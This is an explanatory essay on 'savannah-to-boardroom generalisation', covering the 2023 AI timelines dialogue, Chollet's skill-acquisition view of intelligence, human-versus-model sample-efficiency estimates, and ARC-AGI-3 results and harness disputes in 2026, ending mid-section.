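# Savannah-to-boardroom generalisation: is human-level learning of new tasks a bottleneck for AI?

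## What is savannah-to-boardroom generalisation?

Savannah-to-boardroom generalisation is the human ability to learn work far removed from anything the brain evolved to do. The human brain evolved in people who hunted animals and gathered plants, yet people with much the same brain now write software, argue legal appeals and run companies. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the term is used to contrast humans with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which acquire most of their abilities from enormous amounts of data. Researchers disagree about how much of this difference remains, and about whether AI can take over most paid work while it lasts.

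### Origin of the phrase

The phrase comes from *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue that the forum LessWrong published in November 2023. The debaters were Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch. They spent three hours debating when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their median estimates ranged from four years to forty.

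Cotra used the savannah comparison to help explain why she expected slower progress than Kokotajlo did. She wrote that humans evolved to hunt antelope, and that people with the same genes and the same brain now build rockets and run companies. Language models had generalised further beyond their training data than sceptics predicted in 2020, and larger models generalised further than smaller ones. But she judged that "they have nothing like the kind of savannah-to-boardroom generalization we have". She expected this to cause many small problems wherever a model had to absorb a development that was new to it and use it intelligently.

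Cotra introduced the antelope comparison as something that Eliezer Yudkowsky often says. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for two decades about the dangers of advanced AI. Cotra suspected that the same thought lay behind his older doubt that developers could reach human-like AI by "stacking more layers", or making the same kind of neural network bigger. She also suspected that it lay behind the view of language models as "stochastic parrots" that recombine text without understanding it. She was reconstructing his reasoning, and was not sure he still held the view. In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky used human history to make a related claim about how suddenly an ability can appear, rather than how far it reaches once it exists, which is the subject of the antelope comparison. He argued that human development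 passed some threshold, perhaps in communication or culture, and he expected AI development to have odd thresholds of its own.

The underlying puzzle is about human evolution and does not depend on AI. According to *The brain's versatile toolbox*, the human brain reached its modern form and size between fifty and a hundred thousand years ago, long before farming, cities or writing. Foragers never needed astronomy or board games, and a talent for either would not have left them with more surviving children. Selection favoured something in the brain for other reasons, and it also lets people do these things.

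### Skill and the ability to acquire it

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a version of the savannah comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), four years before the dialogue. He observed that human bodies evolved for running in the East African savanna, yet can climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball, and he argued that human thinking follows the same pattern. Chollet wanted to change how his field measured progress, because researchers were comparing machines with people by their skill at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. He proposed defining intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

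Suppose two systems sort insurance claims into valid and doubtful, and each gets 90% of them right. The first needed ten worked examples to reach that level, and the second needed ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill. The insurer would notice the difference when it launched a new kind of policy and had only forty claims on file, which is more than the first system needed last time but far fewer than the second needed.

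The ten-example system may have had a head start. Perhaps its developers wrote rules for insurance claims into it, or trained it beforehand on millions of claims from other insurers, in which case the ten examples did little more than indicate which familiar job it was to do. The same possibility makes language models hard to judge. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill with unlimited prior knowledge or unlimited training data, and that skill gained in either way is little evidence of how the system would cope with something else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, presumably with abilities that would also serve for other things, but we can't conclude the same about a chess program.

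Chollet gave these ideas a mathematical form. He borrowed from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let S be the shortest program that performs a task well enough, and R the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. H(S) is the information in S, and H(S | R) is what someone who already had R would still have to add to get S. The generalisation difficulty of the task is

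GD = H(S | R) / H(S)

which always lies between 0 and 1. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works afterwards, nothing needs adding and the difficulty is zero. If S runs to 1,000 bits and R supplies only 200 of them, the difficulty is 0.8. A second formula covers prior knowledge, as the share of S that the system's initial state already supplies:

P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

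If two systems have the same P and the same amount of practice, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up with more skill. Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for an arbitrary object, but they are useful as a guide for designing fair tests. A language model trained on much of the public internet starts with a high P for contract law and a low P for the internal procedures of a company that never published them.

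Chollet also ranked kinds of generalisation by scope. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar task, broad generalisation means handling anything that comes up in a whole field of activity such as driving, and extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer too. For humans, evolution takes the developer's place, and people today routinely handle situations that no human met during the species' evolutionary history, which is what savannah-to-boardroom generalisation means.

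He did not think the human ability was universal. People are very good at finding short routes through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules. They can hardly reason about four-dimensional shapes. This is a minor limitation for questions about automation, since existing jobs are mostly ones that people have managed to learn.

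Other writers have questioned whether the definition captures intelligence. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, doubts that so broad a notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the concern that Chollet's definition has become tied to ARC-AGI, the series of puzzle tests he began, and that the tests may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle more than general intelligence. Efficiency can also be measured in different ways. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which presents the third test in the series, lists data, time, computing power and risk as possible resources, but measures only the number of actions a player needs to solve an environment on first contact. An employer would probably measure money and time. We can ask about work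 without settling these disputes, as long as we distinguish having a skill from being able to acquire one and are clear about which resource we mean.

### How a language model comes to do a job

A company might want a language model to process supplier invoices under the company's own rules. The model's first source of ability is pretraining, the largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output. After pretraining, the model can tell an invoice from a receipt and explain sales tax, even though nobody at the company has shown it anything.

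In in-context learning, a model uses instructions, examples or feedback in its current input, with no change to its weights. For example, an employee pastes in the rule that invoices above £5,000 from new suppliers need two signatures, and the model applies it. If the next session starts without that text, the model no longer has the rule.

The company could instead pay for further training on, say, 20,000 of its past invoices. This changes the weights, so the model follows the house style without repeated instructions. But the weights normally stay fixed while a model is in use, so someone has to decide to do the training and provide the data and computing power.

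Transfer is improvement on one task from training on a different one. If the training on invoices also made the model better at checking expense claims, that would be transfer, though between similar tasks.

Continual learning means improving through successive experiences during use while keeping what was learned before. For example, a human clerk who misreads one supplier's odd invoice format in March gets it right in October and still remembers how to read the other suppliers' invoices.

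In-context learning is the easiest of these to overrate. Cotra gave the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A user typed a few English sentences with their French translations, then one more English sentence, and the model translated it. The model already knew English and French from pretraining, so it learned only that the task was translation, though enthusiasts called this learning from a handful of examples. She thought GPT-4, the leading model at the time of the dialogue, was considerably better because it could play an unfamiliar party game after a user explained it, but she acknowledged that the game might have been in its training data. The same doubt applies to many impressive demonstrations. New-task learning here means becoming competent at a task that neither prior training nor built-in knowledge covers, and an observer who does not know what was in the training data will often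 struggle to distinguish it from recall.

### From a gap in learning to slow automation

A gap between people and machines does not by itself delay anything. Aeroplanes cannot land on branches, and air travel has not suffered for it. To get from the gap to a forecast of slow automation takes four premises:

1. The economy keeps posing tasks on which little data exists.
2. People learn these tasks from little experience.
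3. Machine learning systems do not.
4. No substitute for this ability is both good enough and cheap enough.

If all four hold, broad automation has to wait until machines learn new tasks roughly as well as people do.

The first premise is true only if new tasks keep appearing. If the stock of tasks were fixed, developers could gather data on each one and eventually finish. But regulators rewrite rules, companies merge and change their software, and customers turn up with problems nobody has had before. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who debated Cotra in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, goes further. He argues that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but that much of this learning will have to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks, which limits how fast it can go. On his view, developers cannot simply buy the data in advance. The premise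 leaves open how much work involves new tasks. A start-up may meet an unfamiliar task every week, while a payroll office may meet only a few in a year.

"Little experience", in the second premise, has to mean little experience of the new task. A newly qualified solicitor who picks up an unfamiliar area of law in a month has about twenty years of education behind her, as well as whatever abilities evolution built in. Chollet regarded innate assumptions about objects, other agents, numbers and space as the source of human learning efficiency. One can therefore accept the premise and still hold that people are better equipped than machines, not better learners. The distinction doesn't matter to an employer, but it does matter to someone estimating how hard the ability would be to reproduce, because developers might be able to supply the equipment.

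The third premise was Cotra's main point in 2023. She wrote that machine learning was less sample-efficient than people, meaning that it needed more experience to reach a given level of skill, and that in-context learning was not on course to match fast human learning. In-context learning looked "quite subhuman" to her compared with the same models' coding ability. These were judgements about GPT-4 and its contemporaries, so they don't establish whether the premise holds for the models of 2026. The premise also covers two processes, learning by changing weights and learning in context. A system might need vast amounts of data for the first and still do the second quickly. The argument fails if either process works well enough on tasks that are really new.

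Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise, which Cotra herself did not accept. She named several substitutes. Pretraining gives a model what she called "ancestral memory", a store of information about human disciplines that it doesn't need to learn on the job. Developers can also have a system reason explicitly about what it has learned from experience and write those lessons to an external memory, or train it directly on the work they want done. In a later conversation with Narayanan, she also asked whether training on games, code and other simulated settings, where data is easy to collect, might carry over to settings where it is not. Narayanan agreed that this was something to watch for. He and Cotra had different expectations, but he accepted that strong transfer from simulated tasks would count against a speed limit.

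### Strict bottleneck or drag

The conclusion that automation "waits" can mean two things. Human-level learning of new tasks is a strict bottleneck if broad automation cannot happen without it, however good AI's other abilities become. It is a drag if broad automation can happen without it, but more slowly or at higher cost.

Suppose the tax authority changes what an invoice must contain. If the bottleneck is strict, no system without human-like learning can adapt acceptably, so the company has to keep its clerks for such changes. If there is only a drag, the software supplier collects a few thousand corrected invoices, retrains the model and delivers an update six weeks later, and the clerks handle the invoices until then. Similar delays would occur throughout the economy, and their total cost could be very large, but each would be temporary.

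A heavy drag can look like a strict bottleneck for years. If an update costs more than the clerks' wages, the company keeps the clerks, just as it would if no update were possible. Cheaper data collection and retraining would speed up automation if the obstacle were a drag, even with no advance in the underlying ability to learn, but would not relieve a strict bottleneck. This is why the fourth premise covers cost as well as quality. Anyone arguing for a strict bottleneck has to show that the substitutes fail at any realistic price.

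The three debaters disagreed about how much the gap matters. Erdil expected the AI industry of the early 2030s to be valuable but not to transform the economy, and when Cotra asked whether the savannah-to-boardroom gap was the reason, he said it was an important part of the reason. He pictured systems that were very good at some things and bizarrely bad at others, and feared that failures like GPT-4's reported trouble with tic-tac-toe would recur when companies tried to replace people throughout the economy. Even so, he expected engineering, cheaper hardware and better in-context learning to reduce these deficiencies over time. Cotra thought the gap was a real hindrance but would not stop transformative AI. She wrote that overcoming it would take "more scale or more schlep" (tedious practical work) than first appeared. She did not expect the first transformative systems to fit the traditional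 picture of artificial general intelligence, a machine that learns new skills from as few examples as a person needs. Kokotajlo found the abstract argument plausible but was not much moved by it. He replied that GPT-4 was already good at coding and that a large acceleration of AI research seemed close whether or not models learned like people. According to the closing summary, which all three approved, his forecast did not depend on extreme transfer.

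## Do people learn new tasks from less experience than machines do?

The second premise in the argument for slow automation, which most people find obvious, is that people learn new tasks from little experience. Some comparisons with machines put the human advantage at a factor of a thousand or even a million, but nearly all of them either compare an experienced person with a machine that starts from nothing, or count what a person heard and read but ignore everything else that made her a good learner.

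### Words heard and tokens read

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how much language people take in as they grow up. A child in a talkative home hears up to about a million words a month, and a child in a home with little conversation hears perhaps a tenth of that. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds around ten million words a year. By the age of twenty, a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words. GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Frank estimated that the models of that period received between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people do.

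Developers have made their training sets much larger since then. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a figure of 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, gives more than 32 trillion for its V4 models. Suppose we compare V4 with a fifteen-year-old girl from a talkative home who has read heavily since she was eight:

- Words she has heard: 1 million × 12 months × 15 years = 180 million
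- Words she has read: 10 million × 7 years = 70 million
- Her total: 250 million
- Words in the model's training data: 32 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token = 24 trillion
- Ratio: 24 trillion ÷ 250 million = 96,000

The model has processed nearly 100,000 words for each one of hers. This assumes 0.75 words per token, a rule of thumb for English prose that fits computer code badly, but at 0.5 the ratio would still be 64,000. At 0.75, the ratio for Kimi K2 would be about 46,000. Between the first model and a fifteen-year-old who heard only 100,000 words a month and never read a book, it would be 1.3 million.

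A more serious problem is that the girl and the model did not learn the same things. DeepSeek's model can write in many languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which she can't do. A model could learn English grammar as well as a fifteen-year-old from fewer than 24 trillion words, so the ratio overstates how much worse the machine is at learning what she has learned.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, researchers compete to train the best language model on a child-sized amount of text. Its two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, 2026). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) covers more than 30 submissions, which the organisers tested on grammar, other language tasks and generalisation. The winning models did better than some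 that had trained on trillions of words. For these skills, much of the gap between how much text people and models learn from therefore came from the training choices of developers, who had little reason to use less text while more was available.

Language models can learn good grammar from 100 million words, but this doesn't carry over to learning unfamiliar tasks, which is what the premise is about. Frank pointed out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, whereas language models trained on human-sized amounts of text showed no in-context learning at all. He wrote that in 2023, when the challenge had only just begun.

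### Hours of play

Games allow a more direct comparison, because people and machines can play the same one. One example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18.5 years of continuous play if the average game lasted ten minutes. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, for about 60,000 years of game time by one estimate, and reached Grandmaster level in 2019. A professional who practised ten hours a day for ten years would accumulate about four years of continuous play, so on that estimate AlphaStar needed more than ten thousand times as much.

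AlphaStar's training took only weeks because DeepMind ran a great many games at once. This works for StarCraft because anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of the game. A company can't hold thousands of mergers in parallel to learn how to handle one, so the amount of experience needed matters much more for tasks like that.

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller experiment, in which people and machines played a simple platform game that was new to both. The player controls a robot that has to reach a princess. Forty people played without instructions, and the only feedback came when they finished. They took just under a minute on average, or about 3,000 inputs. Standard reinforcement learning methods, in which a program tries actions and adjusts towards those that earn a reward, were too slow to finish.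 A version that also sought out surprising situations finished after about 4 million inputs, some 1,300 times as many as people needed. At the speed people played, that would take about 22 hours.

### What the players already knew

The people in this experiment had seen ladders before. They knew that fire should be avoided and that a princess in a game is probably the goal, while the program started with no knowledge of the world. Dubey and colleagues wanted to know how much of the human advantage came from such knowledge, so they built a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy, and disguised parts of it. The layout, the goal and the shortest route stayed the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

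| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures that disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that also all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
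| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing what a key is for helped, but more general assumptions helped more. People did much worse when they couldn't pick out distinct objects to investigate, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. When every visual cue was removed, they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the experimenters raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The true average may be longer than 20 minutes, since the people who gave up probably found the game harder than those who finished.

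Visual clutter probably doesn't explain why people got worse at the disguised games. Dubey and colleagues ran the learning program on disguised versions of the smaller game, and it did about as well as before on most of them. The exception was the version in which similar things no longer looked alike, where the program took nearly twice as long. They attribute this to its type of neural network, which treats similar patterns alike wherever they appear. So the program had a small built-in advantage of its own.

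Prior knowledge explains part of the factor of 1,300. When the experimenters changed the textures of the smaller game so that its objects gave no hints, people needed 6,500 inputs and the program still needed about 4 million, a ratio of around 600. Hiding all the cues in the larger game slowed people down elevenfold. If it had the same effect in the smaller game, which nobody tested, the ratio would be about 120. Even with all the cues hidden, players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves you left. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they could hardly finish themselves even though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times.

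So most of the human advantage in this game came from what people already knew. The experiment doesn't show whether they would keep any advantage without any of that knowledge. It also shows little about current AI systems, because pretraining gives them some of the same knowledge, such as what a ladder is. ARC-AGI-3, which tests people and modern models on unfamiliar games, is a better guide to current systems.

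Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, the experimenters hid rewards in empty space, but the 30 people who played went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Evolution as prior training

Players may have inherited some of this knowledge. Dubey and colleagues noted that infants already treat objects as connected wholes at about two months and start to group things by similarity at three to five months. They recognise particular objects quickly and accurately at around eighteen months to two years. Players missed the earliest-developing knowledge most. Frank's first explanation for human efficiency is similarly that evolution shaped the mind before it received any data. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a Wellesley College teaching page, raises the same possibility as an objection, suggesting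 that people may come with a pretrained language model. If so, the count of 250 million words for the fifteen-year-old leaves out most of her training.

But evolution can have passed on only a limited amount of stored knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, or two bits, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill 1.6 terabytes, about two thousand times as much. The genome certainly contains no knowledge of contract law, and it has no room for anything like the contents of a pretraining set, especially since it also has to specify the liver and the immune system.

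The genome does have room for instructions on how to build a brain that learns well, which might cover how neurons connect, what an infant pays attention to and what it finds rewarding. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the model it produces, and a small change to that code can greatly alter how much data the model needs. Evolution therefore looks more like a long search for a good training procedure than a long pretraining run.

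The size of the genome helps us judge whether people learn better than machines or only start out better equipped. It suggests better learning for modern work, and perhaps a mixture of the two for things like recognising objects. It also suggests that the learning procedure is fairly compact, which should encourage anyone trying to reproduce it, although it evolved over an enormous number of lives.

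### What a child sees

Frank's second explanation is that the word counts leave out everything a child sees, hears and touches. If the two optic nerves together carry roughly two megabytes a second and a child is awake for twelve hours a day, she receives about 160 terabytes through her eyes by her fifth birthday. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 128 terabytes, so by this measure she has received more data than the model.

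I don't think vision is the main reason children need so few words to learn language. Much of what a child sees is the same few rooms, and very little of it helps with learning grammar, let alone office tasks such as processing invoices. If vision were the main reason, children born blind should need far more words than sighted children, but they learn to talk with modest delays at most, despite receiving none of the 160 terabytes of visual data.

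Attempts to train models on the kind of data a child gets have had mixed results. According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, entrants in one round struggled to combine vision and language in a model that learned efficiently. This may reflect the limits of current methods more than the value of vision. Scientific American reported on a New York University experiment in which a model learned words from video recorded by a camera on one child's head. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, concluded that today's models can generalise in meaningful ways from less input than they get. But learning words for things in view is an early step in a child's learning.

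Frank's third explanation is that adults talk to children simply, about what is in front of them, and respond to what they say. The words alone don't seem to explain the difference, since researchers who trained small language models on speech addressed to children found that it was not uniquely valuable. The exchange itself might, because a child can ask a question or test a guess, and a model in pretraining can't. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* proposes a framework that also attributes the difference to how children learn rather than how much information they receive, but nobody has yet built a machine that learns this way and matches a child.

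### How people got from the savannah to the boardroom

No individual ever went straight from hunting on the savannah to working in a boardroom, although Ajeya Cotra's comparison suggests such a jump. Over the thousands of years in between, people invented writing, arithmetic, money, schools and company law, and each generation taught much of this to the next. A new director has spent two decades learning from the results. She joins an institution whose work is already divided into jobs a person can learn, and her colleagues correct her mistakes.

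Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, drew on this history to reply to people who expect a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread across many fields, and who cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope thought culture was a special cause in the human case. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns disappears when it dies, and only slow genetic change carries over. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn. He supposed that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their successors, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

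These figures are illustrative, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact size. If Pope is right, people became capable of so many things because their culture kept supplying more and better "training data", not because of a small change to the brain. AI developers can't unlock a comparable gain, because they don't throw away billions of steps of learning to make one small design change. Pope concluded that human evolution gives us no reason to expect a sudden jump in an AI's generality without a matching extension of its training data. He still thought fast progress was possible in other ways, for example if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out the data they lacked.

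His argument weakens the savannah comparison in one respect. If culture supplied most of the breadth of human ability, a lawyer is not generalising from hunting antelope to arguing appeals, because she trained on appeals or on something close to them. A language model that has read the same textbooks has had some of the same help.

The best reply is that culture explains where the lessons come from, but not why people can learn them so quickly. Other apes don't learn jobs like accounting even when people raise them, so the human brain must contribute something. Each child learns her share of the culture within one lifetime, from a few hundred million words, while today's models are trained on far more of the same culture. Pope's argument is about how suddenly abilities appear and what evolution can tell us about AI training, but the premise is about people alive now, and we can test it by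 watching them learn.

People learn new jobs more slowly than the phrase "savannah-to-boardroom" suggests. The US Department of Labor rates occupations by the time a typical worker needs to reach average performance. The scale ranges from a short demonstration to more than ten years, and many jobs that call for a degree fall between two and four years. In England, a trainee solicitor needs two years of qualifying work experience as well as examinations. These figures are imperfect measures of learning, because the American ratings are analysts' judgements and professional rules can keep people waiting after they are competent. However, a newly qualified solicitor still needs supervision.

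A trainee gets little data in two years, even though that is a long time for an employer. At Frank's upper rates, she would hear and read about 44 million words, including those at home, which is less than one five-hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's pretraining text. She would also get close to 4,000 hours of practice at work, much of it with comments from a colleague. She might need only an afternoon to learn a smaller change, such as a new tax form. How much she keeps improving with experience in the same job is a separate question.

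### Are people general learners at all?

A different objection is that people only seem adaptable because we judge them by human standards. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, call human generality an illusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that evolution made people good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we cannot see our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player in history. He loses to ordinary chess programs, so in their view he is good only compared with other people.

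Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argue that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no one has unlimited time or memory, and under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

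Goldfeder and colleagues are right about the fraction, but it has little bearing on work. Employers pay for jobs that people have turned out to be able to learn, not for solutions to randomly chosen computable problems, and human adaptability is wide enough to be useful across those jobs. The chess example also leaves out François Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. Carlsen learned from the number of games that fit into one person's life, while the programs that beat him rely on very fast search, and some have learned from millions of games against themselves.

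Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are general learners, but they still think adaptability is what matters. They want the field to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. They propose to measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills, and they reject human performance as the benchmark. They expect many specialised systems to do better than one general system, because a system that spreads its resources over unrelated tasks tends to do each of them worse. They describe their definition as closest to Chollet's, though they object to calling it general.

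Learning speed is different from sample efficiency, though. AlphaStar would do fairly well on speed, because DeepMind could generate its experience quickly, but very badly on the amount of experience it needed. An employer would care mostly about speed if the task were easy to simulate. But when each example has to come from a real customer or a real lawsuit, a system that needs ten thousand examples will learn slowly however fast its computers run.

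### What is left of the premise

A modest form of the premise holds up well. Educated adults can become competent at new tasks with little task-specific experience by machine-learning standards. Learning a whole occupation still often takes them months or years, and they depend on teachers, institutions and a lot of prior knowledge.

There is less evidence for the larger claim that people have a better learning mechanism than machines. The low information content of the genome and the small number of words that children need both support it. But the BabyLM results show that machines can learn some language skills from far less text than developers usually give them, and people lost most of their advantage in Dubey and colleagues' game when the familiar cues were removed. We can't use the ratios of 1,300 or 96,000 to estimate how much more practice a current AI system would need at a new job,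 because the first comes from a program that had no preparation and the second measures the preparation itself. To find out, someone would have to give an educated person and a pretrained model the same unfamiliar task and measure how much experience each needs to master it.

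## Can AI systems master an unfamiliar task in one sitting?

The 2023 dialogue that introduced the savannah-to-boardroom comparison also included a test for it. Suppose a developer trains an AI system to learn new video games by giving it an unfamiliar game in each round of training and rewarding it for its score. The training games are all platformers, point-and-click adventures and visual novels. The system then plays a first-person shooter for the first time and is decent at it after about an hour. Ege Erdil, who expected the slowest progress of the three debaters, said that such a demonstration in 2025 would probably change his mind substantially. Ajeya Cotra would also have moved towards faster timelines, according to the closing summary that she and her colleagues approved.

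To pass, a system must learn a new game quickly within one session, and the game must be very different from those it trained on. Researchers now have good measurements of quick learning, mainly from ARC-AGI-3, the third test in a series François Chollet began. It is much harder to measure how much a new game differs from the training data, because developers rarely publish what their models trained on.

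### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of games, in March 2026. The first two tests in the series used static puzzles. Each puzzle showed a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker had to work out the rule that turned the first grid of a pair into the second.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, she can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until she acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. She might press a key, see a block slide until it hits a wall, and guess that she needs to steer the block to a marked square. If that does nothing, she has to guess again. The first level is easy and introduces the basic rules. Later levels combine those rules in harder ways.

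The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This removes much of the knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game. Players can still rely on basic assumptions, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper on the test, describes a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring information by program length. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Random moves were meant to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the introductory levels.

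The foundation tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, once each, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Participants received a fee for the session plus $5 for every game they finished. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten finished all its levels. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this threshold, not that an ordinary person can solve all of them.

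### How the scoring works

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle of that ranking as the human baseline. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the third-best result. Let h be this number and a the number of actions the AI system took. The score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 50, it scores (20 / 50)² = 0.16, or 16%. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets only 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from inflating the result. (The paper's text gives the highest possible level score as 115%, but the formula as printed allows about 132%.)

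Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the system completes the first k, the score for the game is the smaller of these two numbers:

- (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + n × Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)
- (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

Suppose the system matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, gets the 16% above on the third and never finishes the fourth. The first number is (1 + 2 + 0.48) / 15, or 23%, and the second is 6 / 15, or 40%, so it scores 23% for the game. The final result is the average score over all games.

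The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score, whereas the human players had about twenty minutes per game. The score therefore reflects sample efficiency, not time or money.

The human baseline is also higher than it sounds, because it excludes everyone who got stuck. OpenAI used the foundation's records of human play on the public games to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but a figure well below 100% is plausible given how the baseline was set.

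### The scores in 2026

When the test came out, the leading models could hardly play. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.50% in the April revision of the paper, and the best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also scored below 0.50%, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

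Scores rose quickly from July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% early in the month. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for Anthropic's new model on 24 July, although the foundation didn't have time to test it at its highest reasoning setting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model also finished five public games that no earlier model had beaten, four of them at least as efficiently as humans.

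OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that manages its input, memory and tools. ARC Prize has since reported results for two harnesses, a Standard one that is the same for every company and a Provider Adapter that uses each company's own memory features.

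Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's table of results to 20 November lists three more models above 97%, along with a perfect score for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The table doesn't name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 Astra is the Provider Adapter score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site, gives Standard scores for some of these models, but they are less certain than the foundation's own.

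| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. The technology site TNW admitted in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still very fast.

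### The dispute over the harness

Current models work through a problem in private reasoning before they reply. OpenAI complained in July that the foundation's harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model had access to its past moves and the brief notes in its earlier replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

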